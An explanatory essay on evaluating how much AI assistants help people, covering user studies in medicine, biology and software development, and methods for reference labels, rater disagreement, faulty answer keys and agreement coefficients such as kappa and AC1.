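People with a model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

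Participants missed out on the models' knowledge in two ways. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 95% when the models were given the full scenario. Many participants then left it out of their answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed afterwards, 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

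Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information that the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other, who had added that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care.

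To see whether a benchmark would have predicted these results, the researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but a model's score on questions about a condition was a poor predictor of how well people did with that model on the matching scenario. In several cases the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

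Noise may account for some of the missing correlation, since only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned bleeding around the brain, but it can't explain such a large gap in the scores. An exam question states the relevant facts and lists the possible answers. It doesn't test whether someone can work out which facts to mention or recognize the right answer among several, and Bean and colleagues' participants had to do both.

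Simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones, even though they hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge and ran each scenario ten times with each model, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients did much better than the real ones and varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. A ten-point rise in simulated accuracy went with a rise of only two or three points among real people, and there was no relationship for naming conditions.

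Bean and colleagues did not isolate the reason. A likely one is that a language model prompted to act ignorant still has information about which symptoms matter. It also processes the whole scenario and isn't affected by boredom, and ten copies of it don't differ in schooling or patience as ten people do.

This is evidence against only one kind of simulated patient, built on one model, and a better one may be possible. It seems to support Mondal and Bhardwaj's condition that simulations be calibrated against real deployments. An uplift estimate would also need to simulate people with a search engine, and none of the 300 conversations did.

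All three models date from 2024, and data collection ended that October. Current models are far more capable, so the 34.5% is not a good estimate for today's assistants. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. In their scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge would have left little room to improve, but a model that asked better questions or gave one clear recommendation might have helped a great deal.

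### A study in which people did gain

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a large benefit from newer models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

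Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. People with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate.

People with AI beat people without it on seven of the eight question sets. On the eighth, where everyone received the key published paper, the two groups scored about the same. But the best model alone often did better than people with AI. On a molecular biology test, it scored 0.49, while people with access to several models scored 0.25. On LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, the model scored 0.61 and people with AI scored 0.42. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where people with AI scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. That lead is doubtful, because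 a few participants found some of the questions posted online.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, benchmark scores correctly predicted that AI would help but often overstated how well people would do with it. In Bean and colleagues' study, the predicted direction was wrong too, at least for naming conditions. One plausible reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues' participants received written questions, which they could pass to a model whole. They also had far more time and could check one model against another, and people without AI scored so low that they had plenty of room to improve. The studies differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

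The gain itself also calls for caution, because ten people did most of the short written questions, switching between working with AI and without it. More importantly, the outcome was a score on benchmark questions. Novices answered such questions better with AI, but that improvement may not carry over to physical work. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, where novices could also use models from mid-2025, AI access did not detectably change how many people completed the core workflow.

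### What developers believed about their speed

The easiest proxy to collect is people's own judgment of whether AI helped. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared such judgments with recorded working times. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks.

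Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off than the developers, as economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The "recorded" times were self-reports too, because developers logged how long they spent on each task. So the trial compares two kinds of self-report, logged times and estimated speed-ups. The logs were imperfect, and when the researchers analyzed screen recordings, they excluded any task where the log and the recording differed by more than 20%. But to log a time, developers only had to remember how long the task took, whereas to estimate a speed-up they had to imagine how long it would have taken without AI.

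Becker and colleagues report that developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the logged times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about how AI affected the time either kind took. As in the payslip example, a measure that tracks the outcome well can still miss the effect of the treatment.

The other two studies show milder versions of the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. In Bean and colleagues' study, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they did worse at naming a relevant condition.

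The 19% slowdown comes from a study of only 16 experts working on code they knew very well, with AI tools from early 2025. Its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. In the follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

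METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, because developers kept the tasks where AI seemed most likely to help out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers were probably already holding back tasks in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in that trial recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

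It is hard to say how much difference this made. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favour high values. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase.

METR relies partly on conversations with developers for its belief that they are now faster, and on their expectations for its belief that the missing tasks were the ones where AI helps most. Its first trial showed that developers' reports and expectations can both be very wrong. Turning down paid work at $50 an hour is better evidence than a stated opinion, but someone who wrongly believed that AI saved time would turn it down as well. The tools improved a lot during 2025, so developers may be right this time, but their belief can't settle whether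 they are faster.

For the appeal letters, everyone in both arms should note when they start and finish. Asking the AI arm how much time the assistant saved them is no substitute.

### Counting commits and pull requests

Software records activity counts automatically, so they don't depend on memory, but AI can easily inflate them. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks of the same forecast length when they could use AI. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), but counting lines would have suggested a productivity gain even though the tasks took longer with AI. AI may write longer code that does the same thing, and people may split one job into several, so Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks in advance.

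Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, show how much the choice of count matters. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. A commit is a saved batch of changes, a pull request is a set of changes submitted for review, and a release is a numbered version of the finished software. The table gives the estimated level of each of these counts after developers adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work on their own, where 1.0 means no change.

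| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI raised output by more than 1,600%, by 180% or by 30%, depending on how output was measured, and the effect was smaller the closer the measure was to something a user could install. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

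They attribute this to the fact that people still have to review, combine and release the code, which limits the whole process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value so close to zero means that extra code is of little use without extra human work.

These figures are uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. Matching on past activity reduces that problem but can't remove it. A release with ten new features also counts the same as one with a single fix, so 30% may understate the gain. Flat usage doesn't show that the new apps are bad, since users may need time to find them. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations.

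A count becomes even harder to interpret once people have a target to meet. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests (changes accepted into the main code) within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

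It is less clear how much of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and with coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and AI may or may not have caused it. The 1.46 estimate is also uncertain because developers chose how much to use the tools.

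He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had gamed the target and found few. The median pull request grew rather than shrank, from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than the total, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The data can't show whether the extra bug fixes were repairs to faulty AI code. As He and colleagues acknowledge, none of these checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

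The count did leave out the extra load on reviewers. Each had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. A merged pull request would once have been stronger evidence of quality than passing automated tests alone, because a colleague had usually looked at the code, but by the end of the study often no colleague had.

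Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality probably did not collapse suddenly. This measure would not reveal slower problems, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

A charity that counted appeal letters could make the same mistake. If volunteers with an assistant send twice as many letters, the housing office must read twice as many, and families with valid grounds for appeal may wait longer behind families without them. The number of letters would be a reasonable secondary outcome, alongside the share with a valid ground and some measure of the office's workload.

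### When satisfaction and effort are the outcome

How people feel is sometimes the outcome they want rather than a substitute for it. Under Manyara and colleagues' definition, how a patient feels is as much an outcome as whether the patient survives, so a pain score in a painkiller trial is not a surrogate. Similarly, if volunteers want an assistant that makes an unpleasant job less tiring, their ratings of tiredness measure the outcome directly.

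Developers in the 2025 trial may have valued AI for making their work easier, even if it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues report that after the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them had used during it. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. If many developers would accept slightly slower work for an easier day, completion time missed a benefit of AI. Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that people kept the tool only because they had misjudged their speed. But the retention figure can't distinguish that reason from ease, and the researchers list the trade of speed for ease among the explanations they could not settle.

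A team also cannot assume that AI makes work feel easier. In Zhang and colleagues' study, signs of frustration were 39 percentage points more common in the responses of people with AI, although signs of gratitude and confidence were also more common. A language model estimated these feelings from what participants had written, so the estimates are weaker evidence than participants' own reports would be.

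A study that treats effort as an outcome has to measure it as carefully as any other outcome. Participants in both arms should answer the same question, such as "How tiring was writing this letter?", right after finishing. The team can then subtract one arm's average from the other's, and no participant has to guess what the task would have been like without AI.

A charity that is losing volunteers might reasonably make volunteer satisfaction the primary outcome. But the family's satisfaction on the day the letter is sent can't stand in for the result of the appeal, since they may be delighted with a fluent letter and still lose.

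## What counts as the right answer when experts disagree or the answer key is wrong?

The charity would learn more about a letter from the housing office's reply than from the family's delight. Researchers studying real appeals could wait for the reply and use it as the reference label. The appeal-letter team can't do this, because all its participants write about the same file and the office won't decide one family's appeal several hundred times. The team has to get its labels elsewhere, and it needs a plan for when its experts disagree or make mistakes.

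### Sources of reference labels

The table lists five sources of labels, starting with the one that can usually support the most weight.

| Source | In the appeal-letter study | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Observed result | Whether the office corrects its decision | Comes late or never; depends on the officer as well as the letter |
| Formal check | Recalculating the family's income from the payslips | Settles only what the calculation covers |
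| Adjudicated consensus | Advisers rate separately, then discuss the letter until they agree | A confident adviser sways the others; pressure to agree hides real doubt |
| Majority vote | The rating that most advisers chose | Repeats any mistake that most of them share |
| Single expert | One adviser's rating | Nobody is in a position to notice a slip |

How to rank the evidence depends on the question. The office's decision is the best evidence of whether an appeal worked, but if the officer barely read the letter, the decision is weak evidence of whether the letter gave a valid ground.

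A formal check is the best way to settle a question of arithmetic. *iPad Screencasts as Evidence of Accountable Disciplinary Knowledge* (2016) mentions a textbook problem about the force of the air on a 20 cm by 30 cm sheet of paper at a pressure of 1.013 × 10⁵ pascals. Force is pressure times area, so the answer is 101,300 × 0.06, or about 6.08 × 10³ newtons. The back of the book gives 6.8 × 10³, apparently because somebody dropped a zero, and a student with a calculator can show that the book is wrong. But calculation can't settle whether a vague letter gives a valid ground for appeal, and even an automated checker can contain a faulty test.

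Majority voting can correct mistakes that raters make independently. If each of three advisers is right about a letter 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If each adviser is right only 40% of the time on a hard letter, the majority is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one adviser. Advisers who trained on the same course may make the same mistakes, in which case extra votes add very little.

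Discussion can lead advisers to the right rating on a hard letter if the only one who spotted the crucial sentence points it out. But the adviser who was right may instead give in to a senior colleague, so advisers should write down their ratings and reasons before they talk. A team can also avoid the pressure to agree by pooling experts' separate answers, as Bean and colleagues did with their doctors' lists of conditions.

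### Why raters disagree

Suppose a participant writes a letter that says, "Your figure for our March pay is wrong. Please look at it again." Two advisers fail the letter and one passes it.

When advisers rate the same letter differently, one of them may have carelessly skipped a line. Or the rubric may be vague. If it asks for "a valid ground" without saying whether naming the wrong month is enough, each adviser has to make up a rule. The advisers may also have read the letter carefully, understood the rubric and still had good reasons for either rating, because the letter's chances depend on how closely an unknown officer will look at the March payslips.

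*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one rating of an item is reasonable. It attributes these cases to missing context, which it calls ambiguity, and to incomplete definitions, which it calls vagueness. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, makes the same distinction and gives "stereotype" as an example of a poorly defined concept. On this view, a vague rubric is one cause of indeterminacy, but it still helps to treat it separately because the team can rewrite a rubric in an afternoon, whereas it can't find out missing context such as which officer will open the letter.

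Re-rating is an easy way to check for carelessness. The team gives each adviser the same letter again two weeks later, mixed in with others and without the earlier rating. Most careless mistakes won't happen twice. However, an adviser who thinks both ratings are reasonable might also switch, so a changed rating doesn't prove the first was careless.

Written reasons help to tell these cases apart. An adviser who writes "The letter doesn't mention any error" has missed something, because the March letter does mention one. But if one adviser writes "It mentions March but doesn't say what went wrong" and another writes "It tells the officer where to look," both statements are true. The advisers agree about what the letter contains but disagree about the standard it has to meet.

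The next step is to revise the rubric, for instance by requiring a letter to state what the office did wrong. Advisers who took no part in the revision then rate the letters under the new wording. If they agree, the old rubric was probably too vague. If they still disagree about a letter, and for sound reasons, that letter is probably indeterminate.

A team can take this too far. A rule that fails every letter without the words "counted twice" would produce almost perfect agreement, as the reference number did, but it would also fail letters that an officer would act on.

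### Choosing one rating or marking every reasonable one

Guerdan and colleagues studied how indeterminacy affects the checking of AI judges. Usually, several people rate each item, researchers reduce those ratings to one gold label, and the judge gets credit for matching it. The ratings are forced-choice, so raters must pick either "pass" or "fail" even if they find both defensible. Guerdan and colleagues prefer a response set, in which the rater marks every rating that could reasonably apply. For a pass-or-fail question, the response set can be pass, fail, or both.

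Take three advisers and the March letter. Asma thinks only a pass is reasonable. Ben and Carol think either rating is reasonable, and both choose "fail" when they have to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues describe four ways of turning such responses into a label:

| What the advisers gave | How the team combines it | Label for the March letter |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices | Keep the most common choice | Fail |
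| Forced choices | Keep the share who chose each rating | Pass 0.33, fail 0.67 |
| Response sets | Keep every rating that at least half of them marked | Pass and fail |
| Response sets | Keep the share who marked each rating | Pass 1.00, fail 0.67 |

The shares in the last row add up to more than 1 because Ben and Carol count towards both ratings. The majority label is "fail", even though all three advisers think a pass is reasonable and Asma thinks a fail is unreasonable.

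Adding more advisers would not solve this problem. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal raters' response sets (all the ratings they consider right) only when the task is "fully specified", meaning that the instructions tell raters what to do when several ratings seem right. Without that instruction, one pass and two fails could come from three advisers who each thought only one rating was right, or from three who all thought either rating would do.

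Now suppose the team is choosing between two AI judges. Judge X marks both ratings as reasonable and gives "pass" when it has to choose. Judge Y marks only "fail". Against the majority label, Y is right and X is wrong. Guerdan and colleagues instead compare the shares in the last row of the table with the judge's own, by adding up the squared differences. A smaller total is better:

Judge X: (1 − 1)² + (1 − 0.67)² ≈ 0.11

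Judge Y: (0 − 1)² + (1 − 0.67)² ≈ 1.11

If 30 of every 100 letters are like this one, and both judges judge the other 70 correctly, X matches the majority label 70% of the time and Y matches it 100% of the time. The usual check therefore selects Y. But if the charity wants to count the letters that most advisers could reasonably pass, Y misses 30 of them and X misses none.

The charity might prefer a stricter standard and reject any letter that most advisers could reasonably fail. Both judges would then get the March letter right, if X can mark every reasonable rating. Guerdan and colleagues want whoever uses the scores to choose the standard. A content moderator, for example, may decide to remove a comment that is toxic under only one reading. Forced choice leaves this decision to each rater's habits, and the people who rely on the scores never see it.

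### What the experiments found

The published study tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. An earlier version with eight models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes the method in more detail. The tasks included rating the fluency of summaries, their factual consistency and the toxicity of online comments. The researchers ran each model ten times on each item to estimate its forced choices and response sets.

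They then calculated how often a model that had chosen the negative rating, such as "not fluent", also considered the positive one reasonable. On fluency, this ranged from 10% to 53% across models. (In the March example, the figure is 100% for the advisers, since Ben and Carol both chose "fail" and both thought a pass was reasonable.) So two models can make the same forced choice with very different amounts of doubt.

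The existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues calculated what the human response sets would look like if people had various amounts of doubt, within the range measured for the models. They then used these sets to assess how well the judge selected by each agreement measure would filter out unwanted text and estimate how common a property is.

On toxicity, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The largest loss in the published version is 31%. On fluency, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given the most accurate estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points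 to the error in that estimate. This happened even under the assumption that forced choice hid no uncertainty in people's ratings, because it hid a lot in the models' ratings.

Forced choice sometimes worked. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, selected the judge that best estimated how common the property was. Comparing the full distribution of forced choices usually worked better than comparing majority labels. The best measure of this kind, a version of Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), did nearly as well as response sets until 20% to 30% of the people who chose the negative rating also considered the positive one reasonable.

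The finding that models resolve doubtful items differently is solid, because the researchers measured it directly. Their estimate of the damage is less certain, because it depends on doubts they assumed people had. They also assumed the same level of doubt for every item in a task, whereas real doubt is probably concentrated in a few awkward items. The models they tested are now old, but the proof about forced choices doesn't depend on the model.

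Guerdan and colleagues prefer to specify the task fully by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, raters can mark response sets, although this may take more effort and so cost more. A team that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to correct the rest. In the experiments, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. The method covers only ratings with separate options, so it would not directly help with a score from 1 to 100.

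The easiest change for the appeal letters would be to let advisers answer "could reasonably go either way" and tell them exactly when to use that answer.

### One label or the whole spread of ratings

Many researchers who work on language data now argue that disagreement is information worth keeping, a position known as perspectivism. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on the reader's cultural context, and a majority label records only the larger group's view. A single label also hides risk. If advisers differ in much the same way as housing officers do, a letter that two out of three advisers would pass is riskier for the family than one that all three would pass.

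Settling on one label has practical advantages. The office has to make a yes-or-no decision, and a trial needs a countable primary outcome. Many splits are mistakes that advisers would correct if they discussed the case, and saving the distribution of ratings would preserve those mistakes. Three ratings also give only a crude distribution, because one adviser changing their rating moves it by 33 percentage points.

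Guerdan and colleagues' results complicate the case for keeping the spread of ratings. If raters had to choose a single rating, the spread shows how many chose each one but not how many would also have accepted another. A team that wants to preserve disagreement has to ask raters about their doubts when it collects the ratings.

The better approach for most studies is to adjudicate mistakes of fact and misread rules, and to keep both ratings when the reasons for each survive discussion. The team can then calculate its result both ways. Suppose each arm of the appeal-letter study has 100 letters, with these invented ratings:

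| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly gives a valid ground | 45 | 50 |
| Could reasonably go either way | 5 | 20 |
| Clearly gives no valid ground | 50 | 30 |

The AI assistant raises the share of valid letters by 5 percentage points if the doubtful letters fail and by 20 if they pass. The charity needed a gain of 10 points to justify buying the assistant, so its decision depends on how the doubtful letters are scored. A panel that had to give each letter one label would have made that decision without anyone noticing. With both figures, the charity can ask the housing office how its officers treat letters that name a month but not the mistake.

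### Answer keys with mistakes in them

A team whose experts disagree at least knows that something may be wrong. If a single expert writes the answer key, the team may not learn of a mistake until somebody produces a better answer. This happened to Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) in *TheoPhysEval*, a test of how well AI agents solve physics problems without human help. They gave five agents 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists.

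The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have failed several problems. The researchers looked more closely and consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answers to those problems were all correct. With web access, it solved 49 of the 50 problems. In a test of this size, each error in the answer key takes two percentage points away from an agent that gets the problem right.

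The problems were hard to write and hard to check, which helps explain the errors. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of the parameters, which could mean reworking a long derivation and its accompanying code. One such problem took a specialist about a day. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection, so few people could check a colleague's answer.

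The key also had weaknesses that correcting a calculation couldn't fix. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found two problems that left a convention unspecified. One asked for a new series for π but didn't give the value of N, which changes the formula. The key now accepts the answers for N = 1 and N = 2, the values the agents had chosen. Chandra and colleagues advise checking answers that use any other value by hand, because the key could wrongly mark them wrong.

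Astra's one remaining failure was on a problem with no unique answer. The task was to find a differential equation whose solution matches a plotted curve, and more than one equation fits. The reference solution uses fractional derivatives and a time delay, which stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation". The researchers would have accepted any equation that fitted well by eye, but no agent found one. They concede that the question might look unfair, but kept it because physicists often have to work backwards from imprecise data.

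Chandra and colleagues considered using an AI judge, since physicists can write the same formula in many ways and a language model could translate between them. They decided against it because the judge would add its own errors. Instead, they supplied values for the quantities in each formula and asked for numbers. One problem asks how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light, and the added text gives two masses and asks for the rate at each. This avoids arguments about notation, but an agent that makes a different reasonable assumption can still get a different number.

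Chandra and colleagues describe checking the key by reviewing problems that Astra appeared to fail, which can raise a score but not lower it. If Astra had made the same mistake as a specialist, its answer would have matched the key and nobody would have had a reason to review it. Some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely. But the answers are too hard to guess for many of them to match by luck, so undetected mistakes are unlikely to change the overall result.

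Faulty answer keys seem to be common in physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading benchmarks, and found broken evaluations and models already scoring close to the maximum. Such faults might help explain why Chandra and colleagues' agents did better than agents do on some other physics benchmarks, even though their problems looked harder.

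A wrong key can do more damage in a human-AI trial than in a benchmark, because it may affect one arm more than the other. If unaided participants tend to make the same mistake as the expert who wrote the key, while the AI gives the other arm the right answer, AI will appear to have made people worse at the task.

### Checking a key when the AI may know more than its author

When a strong AI system disagrees with the answer key, someone should review the item. The AI's answer alone is not enough to change the key, and agreement among several models is not enough either, since they may have learned the same mistake from the same texts.

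A good audit also covers some of the items on which the AI and the key agree. Suppose a key has 200 answers and the AI disagrees with 30 of them. Experts review those 30 and find that the key is wrong on 12. They also review a random 40 of the other 170 and find one error, which suggests about four errors among the 170 (170 × 1/40 ≈ 4) and about 16 in the whole key, or 8%. The estimate is rough because it relies on one error in a sample of 40, but an audit of the disagreements alone would have missed the errors among the 170.

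The reviewer should not be the person who wrote the key, and should see the two answers without knowing which one came from the key. Comparing the reasoning also helps, because a solution can reach the right answer through a false step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) uses an AI checker to find the first false step in a physics solution. One version of the checker's instructions describes the reference answer as unverified and possibly wrong, and another describes it as known to be correct. The "unverified" wording suits an audit better, because an audit is meant to question the key.

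Reviewers can often check an answer they could not have produced. They can substitute it into the equation, test it on a simple case whose answer they know, or look up the rule it relies on. Suppose the appeal-letter key lists the duplicated March pay as the only valid ground, and a letter written with AI argues that the office applied last year's income limit. The adviser who wrote the key may not have known the limit had changed, but can look up the current one in a minute. If the letter is right, the key needs a second valid ground.

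The evidence for correcting the answer key should come from outside the AI's explanation, which may be fluent but wrong. A published rule, a fresh calculation or a second expert's separate solution would be enough. If nobody can verify either answer, the team should mark the item as unresolved and report the result with and without it.

Corrections can also introduce bias. If the team reviews only the failed letters from the AI arm, it will find new valid grounds only there, which will inflate the measured uplift. Reviewers should not know which arm a letter came from, and the team should rescore every letter in both arms with the corrected key. Publishing the old key alongside the new one lets readers see how much of the result depends on the changes.

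## How is agreement between raters calculated, and what do the numbers mean?

Even with a corrected key, two advisers will sometimes rate the same letter differently. The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, which is the number of letters that two raters score the same way divided by the number they both scored. Suppose two advisers read the same 100 appeal letters and pass or fail each one on the easy criterion (the letter states the reference number) and on the hard one (it gives a valid ground).

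| | Easy criterion | Hard criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both fail | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first adviser passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second adviser passes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The advisers agree on 90 letters under each criterion. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 are both meant to correct for the agreement that raters would reach by chance. They give the same figure for the hard criterion but very different figures for the easy one.

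### Kappa and the prevalence problem

Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of chance-corrected agreement for two raters who sort items into categories. If a is the share of items on which they agree, and pA and pB are the shares that each of them passes, then

κ = (a − e) ÷ (1 − e)

e = pA × pB + (1 − pA) × (1 − pB).

Here e is the agreement expected if each adviser kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random, without reading the letters. On the easy criterion each adviser passes 90 of the 100 letters, so e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The advisers agreed on 90% of the letters, which is 8 percentage points above e out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. On the hard criterion each adviser passes 50 letters, so e is only 0.50. The advisers again agreed on 90% of the letters, which is 40 points above e out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.80.

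Kappa therefore falls when nearly all the letters pass (or nearly all fail), even if the advisers disagree no more often. This prevalence problem, also called the kappa paradox, complicates trials of AI help because the AI may change the pass rate in one arm. If 90% of the letters written with AI pass and 50% of the others do, ten disagreements per hundred letters in each arm could give a kappa of 0.44 for the AI arm and 0.80 for the other. A reader might wrongly conclude that advisers find AI-assisted letters harder to judge.

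Real ratings show the same effect on a smaller scale. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an AI agent for a data-analysis task. Two researchers separately classified how each person approached four phases of the work. They agreed on 90% of the sessions for implementation, with a kappa of 0.78, and on 85% for planning, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply chance agreement of about 55% for implementation and 35% for planning. Kappa was nearly the same for both phases because chance could explain less of the agreement on planning.

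### The dispute over AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* describes as a "paradox-resistant" alternative to kappa. The formula has the same shape but a different term for chance:

AC1 = (a − g) ÷ (1 − g)

g = 2 × p × (1 − p),

where p is the average of the two advisers' pass rates. On the easy criterion g is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is 0.72 ÷ 0.82 = 0.88. On the hard criterion g is 0.50, the same as e, so AC1 equals kappa.

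Gwet instead assumes that raters are sure about most letters and guess pass or fail with equal probability on the rest, so they can agree by chance only on letters where at least one of them is guessing. Nobody can observe how often they guess, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of passes and fails, treating an even split as a possible sign of guessing. If 90% of letters pass because 90% of them plainly state the reference number, kappa seems unfair because it counts most of the advisers' agreement as possible luck.

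Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that g is the probability that two independent raters with the same pass rate would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. In one of their examples, adapted here to the letters, two advisers each fail 10 letters out of 100, and they fail none of the same letters. This is the lowest agreement possible at those pass rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. Two advisers who each passed 90% of letters at random could expect an AC1 of about 0.78.

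That example is hard to rebut if the study needs to know whether advisers can spot a bad letter. In the original table, when one adviser fails a letter on the easy criterion, the other also fails it only half the time (5 of 10), compared with 90% of the time (45 of 50) on the hard criterion. This difference shows up in kappa but is hidden in AC1. But kappa doesn't show that the advisers were careless on the easy criterion. With so few failing letters, they had little chance to show they could spot one, and a few mistakes had a large effect.

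Printing the four counts is best, because readers can calculate every coefficient from them and see how few failing letters there were. If the team wants a single chance-corrected figure, kappa is the safer choice, since it is zero when the ratings are unrelated. The team could also add more failing letters to the validation set to learn how well advisers recognize them, but kappa would then describe the enriched set rather than the letters in the trial.

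Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 might have a use of its own. In *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, Klein (2018) attributes part of kappa's popularity to common statistical software offering few alternatives. That is less of a problem now that irrCAC, a free package for the R programming language, calculates percent agreement, kappa, AC1 and several other coefficients from the same table.

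### Ratings on an ordered scale

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 2 against a 3 costs as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa charges more for larger gaps. With the common quadratic weights, the charge is the square of the gap, and the formula comes to

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) ÷ (average squared gap expected by chance).

Pairing every rating by the first rater with every rating by the second, regardless of item, gives the gap expected by chance.

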